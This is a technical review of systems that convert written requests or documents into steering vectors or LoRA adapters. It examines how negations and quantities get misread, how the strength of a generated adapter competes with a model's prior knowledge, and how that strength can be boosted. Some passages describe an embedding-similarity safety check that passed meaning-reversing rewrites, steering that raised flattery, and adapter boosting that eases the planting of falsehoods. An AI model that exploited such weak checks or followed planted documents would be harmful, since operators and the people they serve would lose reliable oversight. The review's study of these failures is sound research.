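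The kind of label also matters. Wu and colleagues say that the list is often skewed towards individual words and misses more abstract ideas. Typical entries are "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "specific identifiers or entries in a structured data format". These describe things that occur in a text, whereas "answer only in valid JSON" is a rule for the whole answer. The example answers widen this gap, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to include elements related to the concept even if the result is not fully coherent. A steerer trained this way has mostly learned to make the target model include whatever the request mentions. Given the JSON request, it could well make the model mention JSON or scatter braces through its prose. Nobody appears to have tested that request, so this is an inference from the training data.

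GPT-4o-mini both wrote the example answers and judged the results. When Sun and colleagues trained on answers written by Gemma-2-2B instead, scores were lower. They suspect either that Gemma's answers were worse or that the judge favours text from its own model.

Wu and colleagues built an early generator that gives a rare direct view of how a label can be misread. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a steering vector from a label, then listed the words that each vector made most likely. For the Chinese title of the *Tao Te Ching*, a classic of Taoist philosophy, the top words were all forms of "ethical" and "moral". The first two characters of the title together mean "morality" in modern Chinese, so the generator seems to have treated the book's name as an ordinary word.

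Another test label covered business terms "as well as formatting and coding indicators". The vector's top ten words included "investment", "asset" and "portfolio", but none concerned formatting or code. The steerer may have dropped that half of the request, though ten words give only a partial view of a vector.

### Replacing the vector with a path

HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token of an answer. FLAS, short for flow-based activation steering, instead moves each token's activation in several small steps and recalculates the direction each time. Its trained network v gives the direction and speed of movement, based on the current activation h, a time t and the request c. Starting from the original activation h₀, it takes N steps over a total time T:

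h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

FLAS normally moves an activation in three steps over a total time T, which controls the strength. Because v depends on the activation and the time as well as the request, the path can bend and differ between tokens. If v depended only on the request, the steps would add up to a fixed vector multiplied by T, which is ordinary steering. Jin and colleagues varied T between 0.5 and 2 in training so that one network would work at a range of strengths. They then used T = 2 for every test request, without the tuning that AxBench allows.

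FLAS encodes the request with the target model's own word embeddings and first two layers, all frozen. One trained block uses that encoding to compute the change of activations. The block has 98 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion.

The training loss again rewards the steered model for reproducing example answers, but an extra term penalises similar directions for different requests. Jin and colleagues explain that early in training, the answers alone give only a weak signal for telling concepts apart, and the network can settle on one direction for all of them. Text-to-LoRA's loss leaves room for the same shortcut. Without the extra term, FLAS's held-out score fell from 1.015 to 0.932, and its answers broke down at high strengths.

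On held-out requests, FLAS scored 1.015 with the 2B model and 1.113 with the 9B model, ahead of both HyperSteer and prompting. Its lead over prompting on the 9B model is only 0.022, which is weak evidence that FLAS is better. AxBench's list of held-out concepts is not public, so Jin and colleagues drew their own and took the rival scores from earlier papers. On the 2B model, the choice of 100 test concepts alone could shift the average by 0.038 either way, far too little to explain the lead of 0.407 over HyperSteer.

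UniSteer, from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, also moves activations along a path, but it learns the path without using the target model's answers in the loss. Its training data consist of activations recorded while the target model processed existing texts, each paired with a description such as "Be evil." The network learns to turn random noise into activations that fit the description. For a recorded activation a₁ and noise a₀, it sees a point between them,

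a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁

and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the activation, a₁ − a₀. Here too, the meaning of "evil" comes from whichever texts a dataset labelled that way.

UniSteer takes the target model's current activation and partly returns it to noise by running the process backwards under a description of the current behaviour. It then runs the process forwards under the requested description. Going further back allows a larger change but preserves less of the original activation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the target model, steering this way raised the average score for three unwanted traits, including flattery, from 4.1 to 77.7 out of 100.

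UniSteer helped much less with strict rules. One test used prompts with up to ten constraints, such as a required phrase, and counted the answers that passed all the automatic checks. UniSteer raised the share from 10.4 to 13.1 percent with Qwen2.5-7B, even though the constraints were still in the prompt. With up to five constraints, the share stayed at 21.5 percent. Shi and colleagues also tuned the strength for each benchmark and target model, and they designed the training data to cover the kinds of request tested. The results are therefore weak evidence of how UniSteer would interpret a new kind of request.

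FLAS's paths are harder to inspect than HyperSteer's vectors. With HyperSteer, a reviewer can save the 2,304 numbers for a question and list the words they promote, as Wu and colleagues did. With FLAS, a 128-token answer involves at least 128 different changes, or about 295,000 numbers. No single vector represents these changes well, because the average cosine similarity between changes at different tokens was 0.294, where 1 would mean the same direction. Each change also depends on the text so far, so the reviewer has to record the changes while the model is answering, and a different answer to the same question will produce different ones.

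The first steps of a FLAS path also reveal little about the request, so a reviewer who examined only those steps could mistake one request for another. Jin and colleagues found that the paths for all the concepts they plotted started in a shared direction, then bent towards separate regions. A version of FLAS with a single step would be simpler to examine, but it scored 0.837 instead of 1.015. Larger steps could strengthen a weak effect, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that stronger steering generally brings larger unintended changes.

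UniSteer can pick which of several candidate descriptions best fits an activation. It runs the activation backwards and forwards under each description and chooses the one that reproduces the activation most accurately. In a test on toxic and non-toxic text, this gave the right label 80 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the target model. A reviewer could apply the same procedure to a steered activation and see whether the chosen description matches the request. However, the same network would be making the change and checking it. If it had learned the wrong meaning for a description, it would probably use that meaning in both steps, and the check would show a match.

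## Where can the meaning of a request be lost, and how does the error travel?

A writer's intention goes through five conversions before it becomes an answer from the configured model:

intended behaviour → written request → embedding → generated update → configured model → behaviour on an input

Text-to-LoRA follows this order exactly, and its update is an adapter. HyperSteer has no frozen encoder, but its interpreter also compresses the request into a single activation before it outputs a vector.

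The steps after the embedding have no access to the original words. If the encoder or the generator loses the "not" in a request, the target model can't check the update against the original text, and the error carries into every answer the update affects.

### Four sources of drift

Suppose a gym manager sets up a chatbot for members and writes the request "do not give medical advice". Four things could cause the chatbot to depart from what the manager wants.

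The request may leave something out. It doesn't say what the chatbot should do when a member reports chest pain, though the manager would surely want it to recommend calling an ambulance. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how models behave when a prompt omits such requirements, using 60 plausible requirements from three tasks. The models often guessed the missing requirements, but inconsistently, and the guesses were more likely to degrade when developers updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse. An interpreter probably adds more guesswork, because its training examples also fill gaps in a request.

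The interpreter may make a reading error in which it picks up the subject of the request but misses the "not". It then outputs an update that makes the chatbot more willing to discuss symptoms and doses.

With a strength error, the update pushes the chatbot towards declining, but too weakly to overcome its habit of answering. In *The Override Gap*, Cheng, Shi and Li (2026) trace a failure of Doc-to-LoRA to adapters that act on the right layers but are too weak to override facts the target model knows well.

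Finally, the chatbot may decline medical questions as requested but, as a side effect, also begin to decline questions about cancelling a membership.

The same bad answer can have different causes. If the chatbot recommends a dose of painkillers, the update may be based on a misread request (a reading error) or may be too weak (a strength error). Scaling up the update should help to tell them apart, because the chatbot then gives less advice if the refusal was too weak and more if the request was misread.

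### Two limits set by the embedding

In a system like Text-to-LoRA, the update depends on the request s only through its embedding g(s). So for any two requests,

if g(s₁) = g(s₂), then h_θ(g(s₁)) = h_θ(g(s₂))

A generator produces the same update for any two requests with the same embedding, however good it is. LoRAGen starts from random noise, so it produces the same distribution of updates for both requests.

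Two different requests probably very rarely get exactly the same vector, so the practical concern is requests whose vectors are nearly the same. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard decoder-only language model, which processes text from left to right, almost surely gives different prompts different final activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no exact matches. The proof does not cover Text-to-LoRA's encoder, gte-large-en-v1.5, which processes text in both directions, but an exact match would be surprising there too.

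How much can the behaviour differ when the embeddings are close? Suppose the generator is smooth with constant L_H, meaning that a change in the embedding changes the update by at most L_H times as much. Suppose the target model is smooth in the same sense with constant L_M, so that a change in the update changes its behaviour by at most L_M times as much. If b(s) is the behaviour under request s, then

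|b(s₁) − b(s₂)| ≤ L_H · L_M · ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖

Let b be the probability that the chatbot gives medical advice when a member asks for it. "Give medical advice" should make b equal 1 and "do not give medical advice" should make it 0, so the behaviours should differ by 1. If the two embeddings are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) = √0.1 ≈ 0.316

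and L_H·L_M has to be at least 1/0.316, or about 3.16. If the product were only 2, the behaviours could differ by at most 0.63. A chatbot that gave advice 90 percent of the time under the first request would then still give it at least 27 percent of the time under the second.

However, a product of 3.16 is easy for a neural network to reach. Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers with a guaranteed limit on this kind of constant, and had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴ to match the accuracy of an ordinary small model. Such limits can be far above the true constant, but *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that standard attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs, and that computing a network's constant is intractable in general. The inequality therefore shows how sharply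 the output has to change over a short distance, which the interpreter has to learn from its training data, but it does not show that an interpreter must confuse the two requests.

Paraphrases make the learning problem harder. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. In gte-large-en-v1.5, the paraphrase had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, while the negation had 0.95. If requests follow the same pattern, a generator has to keep behaviour the same for the more distant paraphrase and reverse it for the closer negation.

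### Negation, quantities and exceptions

The polar bear sentence is fairly typical. Cao ran the same comparison on a large set of sentence pairs with ten embedding models. When people had rated two sentences as roughly similar in meaning, the first was closer to its own negation than to the second in 52 percent of cases. Even when people had rated the two as nearly equivalent, the negation was closer in 23 percent of cases.

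*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a safety check in a working agent system. The check compares the embeddings of an instruction and its rewrite, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it flagged none. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.9608.

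The score handled changed quantities and weakened obligations worse than negations. Frias measured how often it rated a rewrite that changed the meaning as a bigger change than a faithful one, where guessing would give 50 percent. In two sets of examples, the figure was 43 to 44 percent for negations, 16 and 7 percent for changed quantities, and 0 and 12.5 percent for "must" weakened to "should". The score mainly follows the wording, and changing "must" to "should" alters one word, while a faithful rewrite can alter most of them.

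The encoders did much better when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that changed about the same number of words. The two best encoders ranked the pairs correctly 79 to 90 percent of the time, and one from the same gte family as Text-to-LoRA's encoder scored 81.5 percent on one of the two tasks. These percentages are rough because each task had only ten pairs of each kind.

Embedding models also handled quantities poorly in a larger test. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models could match a question, such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, with the correct one of two answers, such as an investor who owns 20 percent rather than one who owns 5 percent. The models chose correctly 54 percent of the time on average, against 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy depended on how the number was written, ranging from 62 percent for numbers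 such as 0.5 down to chance for four-digit integers. Requests to keep answers under 50 words and under 500 words could therefore have embeddings that are hard to tell apart, though the study used financial sentences and did not test instructions.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) tested exceptions with search queries such as one for an actor's films "apart from" a named title. MPNet, a widely used encoder, ranked the right document first 69 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. *E-SENS* (2026) points out that a search system may score a document highly precisely because it matches the term the user wanted to exclude. The embedding of "answer any question except medical ones" could likewise be close to that of a request to answer medical questions.

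MPNet did worse on a test that gives a model two contrasting queries and two documents, and requires it to rank the documents correctly for both queries. It succeeded on 8 percent of the query pairs, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. A score that far below chance suggests it usually put the same document first for both queries. Truong and colleagues then trained MPNet further on examples of negation and hedging, which raised the score to 41 percent but lowered its average on general search tasks from 43.1 to 35.8. Developers of an interpreter could accept the lower search scores because they don't need the encoder for search.

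All of these tests compare two embeddings using one similarity score, but a generator receives the whole vector and can learn to give a few of its numbers a large weight. Cao improved the separation of negated sentences by reweighting the dimensions of existing embeddings, without retraining the encoder. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied the text encoders of models that match images with captions, and found that adding "not" moved an embedding by 31 percent of its length. The direction of this shift was fairly consistent between concepts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The embeddings contained information about negation, and the failure came from how the systems used it.

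The "not" therefore probably reaches Text-to-LoRA's generator, but it is unclear whether training taught the generator to use it. The training descriptions specify which task to perform, so pairs that differ only in a prohibition are probably rare. The generator also trained on many wordings of each task, so it may ignore a "not" as just a difference in wording. It could do so and still pass the test with mismatched descriptions.

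*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) compared adapters that Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE generated from different documents with adapters trained directly on documents. The directly trained adapters were nearly orthogonal to each other, while the generated ones pointed in much more similar directions. This could mean that the generators respond too little to differences between texts. But every generated adapter could also contain a useful common part, with the document's content in the remainder, so the similarity is only weak, indirect evidence of misreading.

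### Scattered failures and all-or-nothing failures

A misread prompt and a misread adapter can have the same average failure rate and very different consequences. Suppose a model with an instruction in its prompt misreads it in 1 percent of cases, independently for each query. Suppose an interpreter has a 1 percent chance of misreading the same instruction when it generates an adapter, and that the adapter then fails on every query or on none. With n = 1,000 queries and p = 0.01, the results are:

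| | Prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures, np | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | np(1 − p) = 9.9 | n²p(1 − p) = 9,900 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 99.5 |
| Chance of no failures | 0.004% | 99% |

The misread adapter is easier to catch by testing before use, because the first test query exposes it. With the prompt, 20 test queries have only an 18 percent chance of showing a failure, and a 95 percent chance requires 299 queries. But if nobody tests the adapter, all 1,000 answers are wrong.

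Repetition also helps only when the request is given as a prompt. Asking three times and taking the majority answer then cuts the failure rate from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, as long as the errors are independent. A faulty adapter will give the wrong answer all three times. Keeping the request as text and generating the adapter only when needed, which *vSFT* lists as an advantage of these systems, is not enough to fix this. A generator without randomness will turn the same text into the same faulty adapter each time, so the operator would have to reword the request.

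Real adapters are harder to test than the calculation suggests. An adapter that has lost the "not" in "do not give medical advice" may still answer questions about opening hours correctly. If 2 percent of members' questions are medical, 20 randomly chosen test questions have only a 33 percent chance of including at least one, so the tester has to deliberately choose questions that the request covers.

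The assumption that prompts fail independently is also inaccurate. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple tasks in groups of four closely related prompts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its failures had been independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would have got all 16 attempts on a group right about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time because its failures clustered on particular prompts.

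Between different prompts in a group the clustering was much weaker, with a correlation ρ of 0.09 to 0.20 for the top 12 models. Correlation of this kind increases the variance to

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 different questions under one instruction were correlated to the same degree, the variance would be about 900 to 2,000, far above 9.9 but well below 9,900. Kelly and colleagues did not test questions that share an instruction, so this range is only an illustration.

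When a model repeats a task, misreading the prompt can cause errors almost as systematic as those from a bad adapter. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four coding models repeatedly on 50 tasks. GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 of them and Llama 4 on 33, and the models tended to produce the same wrong fix on each run. Seven tasks misled at least three of the four models.

### The training loss, the writer's intent and the prompt

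An interpreter seems to be the kind of system that AI alignment researchers worry about, one that optimises something other than what people want. Its training minimises a loss on example answers or existing adapters, and that loss has no term for the writer's intent. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum post, describes a related danger inside a single AI system, which might pass a person's command through a "likely-misaligned" interpreter module before acting on it.

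If this account is right, interpreters should be accurate where the loss rewarded accuracy and unreliable elsewhere. HyperSteer's weaker results on held-out requests and FLAS's need for an extra penalty are consistent with this. But this evidence supports only the claim that the loss is an imperfect substitute for intent. It gives no reason to think that an interpreter has aims of its own, because gaps in its training are enough to explain a misreading.

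A language model with an instruction in its prompt is a learned interpreter, just like a model that generates an adapter. Both were trained to minimise a loss, and both have to convert words into behaviour. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as a low-rank change in the block's weights, although the model never computes that change explicitly. On this view, prompting and generating an adapter are two ways of turning text into a weight update.

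Experiments with prompts support the reply, especially for negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into questions that models had answered correctly. Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers stayed the same, such as "Madrid" when the question asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated 52 percent of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 40 percent. Both models have successors, but Kelly and colleagues found a similar weakness in current models, which sometimes gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle after its key detail had changed.

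The failure also occurs with direct instructions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that forbid a particular word. The prohibition had made the forbidden word more likely in 27 percent of the failures and 13 percent of the successes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that models can follow one instruction and fail on a nearly identical one, such as one with a different numerical limit.

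Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that people in various dilemmas should, or should not, take some action. Four small models supported the action 24 percent of the time when the statement used "should" and 77 percent when it used "should not". Setting the models to give the same output every time did not reduce the problem, so random sampling was not the cause. The percentages overstate the effect somewhat because the scoring counted every rejection of "should not" as support. The test also concerned opinions rather than obedience to instructions.

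The reply is right that prompts do not guarantee a correct reading, but it is less convincing as a claim that the two routes are equally risky. A large language model has learned about negation from far more text than the 479 tasks used to train Text-to-LoRA's generator. It can also reason before it answers. In Elkins and Chun's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57 percent less sensitive to negation than the version without reasoning. Text-to-LoRA generates an adapter in one pass, without a similar chance to correct itself.

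The equivalence between prompts and weight updates is also limited. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in a text and finds a different update at each one. A prompt's effect therefore changes with each word of the answer, while a generated adapter is fixed before the model receives the question.

The closest direct comparison is AxBench, but it tests whether models can include a concept in their answers, so a steerer can do well without handling negation. Nobody seems to have given an interpreter and a prompted model the same pairs of opposite requests and counted how often each did the opposite of what was requested.

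## Why can a request that was read correctly still fail to take hold?

An adapter can encode the right meaning and still have no visible effect, because the target model's existing beliefs and habits can outweigh it. If a document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon, the adapter generated from it may push the model towards "Lyon", but not enough to stop it answering "Paris". Researchers have studied this failure most closely in interpreters that read documents, since anyone can check the answers against the text.

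### How a document becomes an adapter

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that most of this research uses. The frozen target model first processes the document, and the software records every token's activations at every layer. A second network turns the activations entering each layer into the A and B matrices for that layer. Text-to-LoRA has only a single vector to work from.

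The second network is modelled on the Perceiver, a design that condenses an input of any length into a fixed number of vectors. Eight learned query vectors draw information from all the document's tokens, and each result becomes one row of A and one column of B. The adapter therefore has rank 8 for any document up to 8,000 tokens. The system splits longer documents into chunks and stacks their adapters. In each layer, it adapts only the matrix that maps the MLP block's result back to the residual stream.

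In training, the generator learns to make the target model behave as if the document were in its prompt:

L = KL( p_W(y | x, document) ‖ p_{W+ΔW(document)}(y | x) )

The first term is the target model with the document in its prompt, and the second is the same model with the adapter and no document. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second model's word probabilities are from the first's. The training set had about 3.2 million texts, mainly educational web pages, with questions that a larger model wrote about them. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, a Gemma-2-2B model with a generated adapter reached 82.5 percent of the score it gets with the passage in its prompt.

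In SHINE, Liu and colleagues append learned "memory" tokens to the document and add a trained LoRA adapter to the target model while it processes the text. A small transformer then takes the memory tokens' activations from all layers, exchanges information between them, and outputs a second LoRA adapter that encodes the document. The part of this adapter for an early layer can depend on activations from later layers, whereas in Doc-to-LoRA it depends only on activations up to that layer. Liu and colleagues pretrained SHINE to make the target model reproduce a document from the generated adapter alone, sometimes generating the adapter without the last 10 to 30 percent of the text. They then trained it on questions and answers.

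### The override condition

Cheng and colleagues describe a conflict between a document and the model's existing knowledge as a contest between two answers. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the highest logit wins if the model always picks the likeliest token. Let ℓ be the logits of the target model without the adapter and ℓ′ the logits with it. The pretrained margin is the original answer's lead over the document's answer:

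Δ_prior = ℓ(original) − ℓ(document)

The adapter margin is how far the adapter shifts the contest towards the document:

Δ_adapter = [ℓ′(document) − ℓ(document)] − [ℓ′(original) − ℓ(original)]

The document's answer wins only if Δ_adapter > Δ_prior. This is the override condition.

Suppose the target model gives "Paris" a logit of 14 and "Lyon" a logit of 8, so the pretrained margin is 6. The adapter raises "Lyon" by 3 and lowers "Paris" by 1, so the adapter margin is 4 and "Paris" still wins by 2. If an operator multiplies the adapter's effect by 1.6, the adapter margin becomes 6.4 and "Lyon" wins by 0.4.

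| | Paris | Lyon | Chance of Lyon, if only these two compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 14 | 8 | 0.2% |
| Adapter as generated | 13 | 11 | 12% |
| Adapter effect × 1.6 | 12.4 | 12.8 | 60% |

The unboosted adapter multiplies the odds of "Lyon" by about 55, but this is still a complete failure on a test based only on the model's top answer. The example assumes that the logits move in proportion to the adapter, which is only approximately true in a real network.

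Cheng and colleagues argue that the generator pushes too weakly because its training never exposes it to the pretrained margin. Training documents seldom contradict what the model learned in pretraining. A text that repeats a familiar fact requires no push, and one about an unfamiliar subject requires only a small one. Training therefore does little to teach the generator the much stronger push that a contradiction requires, and its push does not grow with the margin.

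The training target also limits Doc-to-LoRA, which copies a model that doesn't always follow the document it is given. With the document in its prompt, Gemma-2B gave the document's answer to 63.8 percent of questions about the most firmly established facts, so a perfect copy would still fail on more than a third of them. This limit doesn't explain Mistral-7B's failures, because that model followed the document on 98.3 percent of 60 conflict questions with the document in its prompt, but on only 55.8 percent of conflicts with the adapter instead.

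### Testing the explanation

To test their account, Cheng and colleagues wrote KID-Bench, 489 questions that each come with a short document. In 245 questions, the document describes invented companies, people and treaties. Another 50 are meant to combine a new fact with something the model already knows. The remaining 194 contradict the model's knowledge at one of three levels, which are light (the 2028 Olympics are in Berlin), medium (light travels at 250,000 km/s) and deep (the capital of France is Lyon). An answer counts as correct if it contains the document's version.

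With Doc-to-LoRA's adapters, Gemma-2B answered 96.7 percent of the questions about invented things correctly, but it scored only 57.8 percent on light conflicts, 55.7 percent on medium and 46.4 percent on deep. The generator can evidently read short documents of this kind, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of the failures on conflicts.

The three levels are rough human judgements, and with only 60 to 70 questions in each, the differences could be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also sorted the 194 conflicts by the probability that the model gave the true answer before it had an adapter. Accuracy fell from 68 percent in the quarter where that probability was lowest to 16 percent in the quarter where it was highest. The decline was less regular on Mistral-7B, where accuracy was 55, 59 and 58 percent in the first three groups and 19 percent in the last, which had only 16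 questions.

An adapter that failed on one wording of a question usually failed on the others too. The 194 conflict questions cover 72 facts, each in two or three wordings. Gemma-2B gave the document's answer to every wording for 32 facts, to none for 26, and to some for 14. In this respect, a weak adapter tends to fail much like one built from a misread request.

Cheng and colleagues call another result their strongest validation, but it is not evidence at all. They measured both margins for each of the 194 questions and found that the override condition predicted the winner every time. Rearranging the definition of the adapter margin gives

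Δ_adapter = [ℓ′(document) − ℓ′(original)] + Δ_prior

so Δ_adapter exceeds Δ_prior exactly when the document's answer has the higher logit with the adapter on. The prediction could not have failed.

In the same measurements, the adapter margin varied widely across documents, with a standard deviation 1.61 times its mean. Cheng and colleagues had first described the margin as constant, but they now claim only that it does not depend on the pretrained margin. If the margins followed a bell curve, about 27 percent of them would be negative, meaning that the adapter pushed away from the document's answer. The true distribution may be lopsided and have fewer negative values, but a spread this wide makes it doubtful that every failure came from the adapter pushing too weakly.

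Changing the adapter's strength directly gives better evidence. When Cheng and colleagues multiplied the adapter in a quarter of the layers, accuracy on Gemma-2B's deep conflicts rose from 46.4 percent without a boost to 68.1 percent at a factor of 2 and 76.8 percent at a factor of 3. Most of these adapters must therefore have had the right content. But 23 percent of the questions were still answered wrong at a factor of 3, and some of the adapters for those questions may have had the wrong content.

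Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, found a similar effect of prior belief with SHINE and Qwen3-8B. They gave the model 3,268 questions that it could answer correctly, with one false answer in the adapter and a different one in the prompt. The model followed the prompt on 57.1 percent of the questions, followed the adapter on 27.2 percent, and kept its original answer on 8.8 percent. Before the test, the average probability it gave its original answer was 0.962 for the questions where it kept that answer and 0.885 for those where it followed the adapter.

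The prompt's advantage depended little on which false answer it contained. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the two statements, so that the prompt gave the other answer, the model still followed the prompt in 71 percent of the cases where it had done so before. A generated adapter may therefore have to compete with the user's text as well as with the model's training.

### Boosting the adapter

Cheng and colleagues propose two remedies that need no retraining. The first, Selective Layer Boosting, ranks the layers by the size of their generated matrices, ‖A‖ × ‖B‖, and multiplies the adapter by 1.75 in the top quarter. On 30 deep conflicts, this raised accuracy from 23 to 43 percent, while boosting randomly chosen layers gave 31 percent and boosting the layers with the smallest matrices gave no improvement.

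The second, Conflict-Aware Internalization, first puts the question to the target model without the adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "not sure", the system applies the adapter unchanged. Otherwise it assumes that the model has a belief to overcome, and multiplies the adapter by 2 in the top third of layers. The results for Gemma-2B, in percent, were:

| | Invented facts | Combination | Light conflicts | Medium | Deep |
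|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter as generated | 96.7 | 68.0 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Selected layers boosted | 95.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Boosted if the model is confident | 97.1 | 64.0 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt, no adapter | 97.6 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

On Mistral-7B, conflict-aware boosting raised accuracy on deep conflicts from 53.6 to 72.5 percent. Cheng and colleagues chose the settings on KID-Bench itself, but the same settings also raised accuracy on 30 new conflicts, from 50.0 to 76.7 percent.

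The confidence check in "conflict-aware" boosting probably contributes little to these gains. Its precision is only 0.18, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it triggers the boost on almost every question. On Mistral-7B, multiplying the adapter by 2 in the top quarter of layers, without any check, also gave 72.5 percent.

Boosting selected layers adds less than 2 percent to the response time, but the confidence check adds about 60 percent because the model has to answer twice. Boosting can also reduce accuracy on some other questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Gemma-2B scored 31.5 percent without an adapter, 28.0 with an adapter from an unrelated document and 20.2 with conflict-aware boosting. Mistral-7B showed no such loss. Cheng and colleagues restored Gemma's score to 31.2 by switching the adapter off whenever the question and the document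 shared no word of four or more letters.

Putting the document in the prompt, with a sentence telling the model to trust it over prior knowledge, worked better than either remedy. On the medium and deep conflicts, Gemma-2B gave the document's answer 99.2 percent of the time with this prompt, compared with 76.9 percent with conflict-aware boosting. Cheng and colleagues object that someone must know about the conflict to write that sentence, and that an attacker who controls the prompt can remove it. The first objection is weak for an operator who always wants the model to follow the document and can put the sentence in every prompt.

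The result also suggests a way to improve the generator. Doc-to-LoRA learns by copying a prompted model, so developers could add that sentence to that model's prompt and include contradictory documents in the training set. Cheng and colleagues suggest training on conflicts but have not tried it.

### Boosting a misreading

Boosting also strengthens a misreading. Suppose that, when asked for a dose of a prescription drug, the target model behind the gym manager's chatbot already favors declining by a margin of 6. The interpreter misses the "not" in "do not give medical advice" and generates an adapter that pushes towards naming a dose with a strength of 4. Without a boost, the chatbot still declines, so the misreading does no harm on this question. A boost of 1.6 raises the push to 6.4, which exceeds the margin of 6, and the chatbot names a dose.

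These are the same numbers as for Paris and Lyon. The override condition doesn't depend on what the writer meant, so a boost that makes a correct reading win will also make an incorrect one win. The target model's resistance blocks some legitimate corrections and some misreadings, and boosting lets more of both through. The conflict-aware version is meant to boost hardest when the model is confident, which is when the model's own knowledge would be most likely to block a mistake.

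Cheng and colleagues recognise this danger for malicious documents, because boosting makes it easier for an attacker to plant a falsehood. They recommend accepting only documents from authenticated sources and having a second system check the model's answers. Authentication would not help the gym manager, whose request was genuine and correct. The second system could help if it compared the answers with the original request.

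### From facts to behaviour

All the evidence for the override condition concerns facts with short answers. Nobody appears to have measured the two margins for an instruction about behaviour, so the case for applying the condition to such instructions is indirect.

Models resist behavioural instructions that go against their training, even when they receive them as text. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of such instructions, calls this "cognitive inertia". In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) studied a simple kind of rule, a prompt that gives a familiar word a new meaning, such as "doctor" meaning "forest". Across 11 models, the old associations reduced the new meaning's lead over the familiar one. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, the reduction was larger where the old association was stronger.

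Some evidence suggests that influences on behaviour add up in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a steering vector shifts the log-odds of a model behaving like a given persona in proportion to the vector's strength. A strong enough habit should then outweigh a weak steering vector, as a strong belief outweighs a weak adapter.

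However, the strength of a habit can vary from one question to the next, unlike a belief about the capital of France, which has roughly one strength. An adapter that pushes the gym chatbot towards declining by a margin of 4 will succeed where the model's habit of answering has a margin of 2 and fail where it has a margin of 6. The chatbot might decline to discuss surgery but still recommend painkillers for a headache. With a strength error in behaviour, the chatbot would therefore follow the instruction on some questions but not others, and a tester who tried only questions where the habit is weak would miss the error.

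Charakorn and colleagues ran one test that comes close to giving an instruction. They reversed the usual arrangement by having the generator turn the question into an adapter and leaving the passage in the prompt. In their published examples, the question came with an order to output only the answer. The model's replies covered 59 percent of the correct answer's wording, compared with 19 percent for a model without the passage, so it often acted on the question. But only 4 percent of the words in its replies belonged to the answer, because it wrote whole sentences about "the provided text". The format order apparently had little effect. The test can't show whether the generator misread the order or produced an adapter whose effect was too weak, and the generator had been trained only to handle documents.

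A generator trained on behaviour can have the opposite problem, producing adapters that are too strong. *LatentSkill* used SHINE's architecture to turn written skills into adapters and tested them at different strengths on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. On one set of tasks, success rose from 43.6 percent without an adapter to 74.3 percent at 0.6 times the generated strength, but fell to 22.9 percent at 1.2 times. On tasks in unfamiliar settings, it rose from 47.0 percent to 70.9 percent at half the generated strength, but fell to 8.2 percent at 1.2 times.

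The skill adapters were thus too strong as generated, and the kind of boost that helps with facts would have made them worse. The difference may be partly because *LatentSkill* scaled the whole adapter, while Cheng and colleagues boosted only some layers. The best strength also varied by task. In the unfamiliar settings, using 0.6 for every task scored 22 percentage points lower on tasks that involve heating an object than using the best strength for those tasks. An operator would therefore need to tune the strength up or down for each kind of behaviour.

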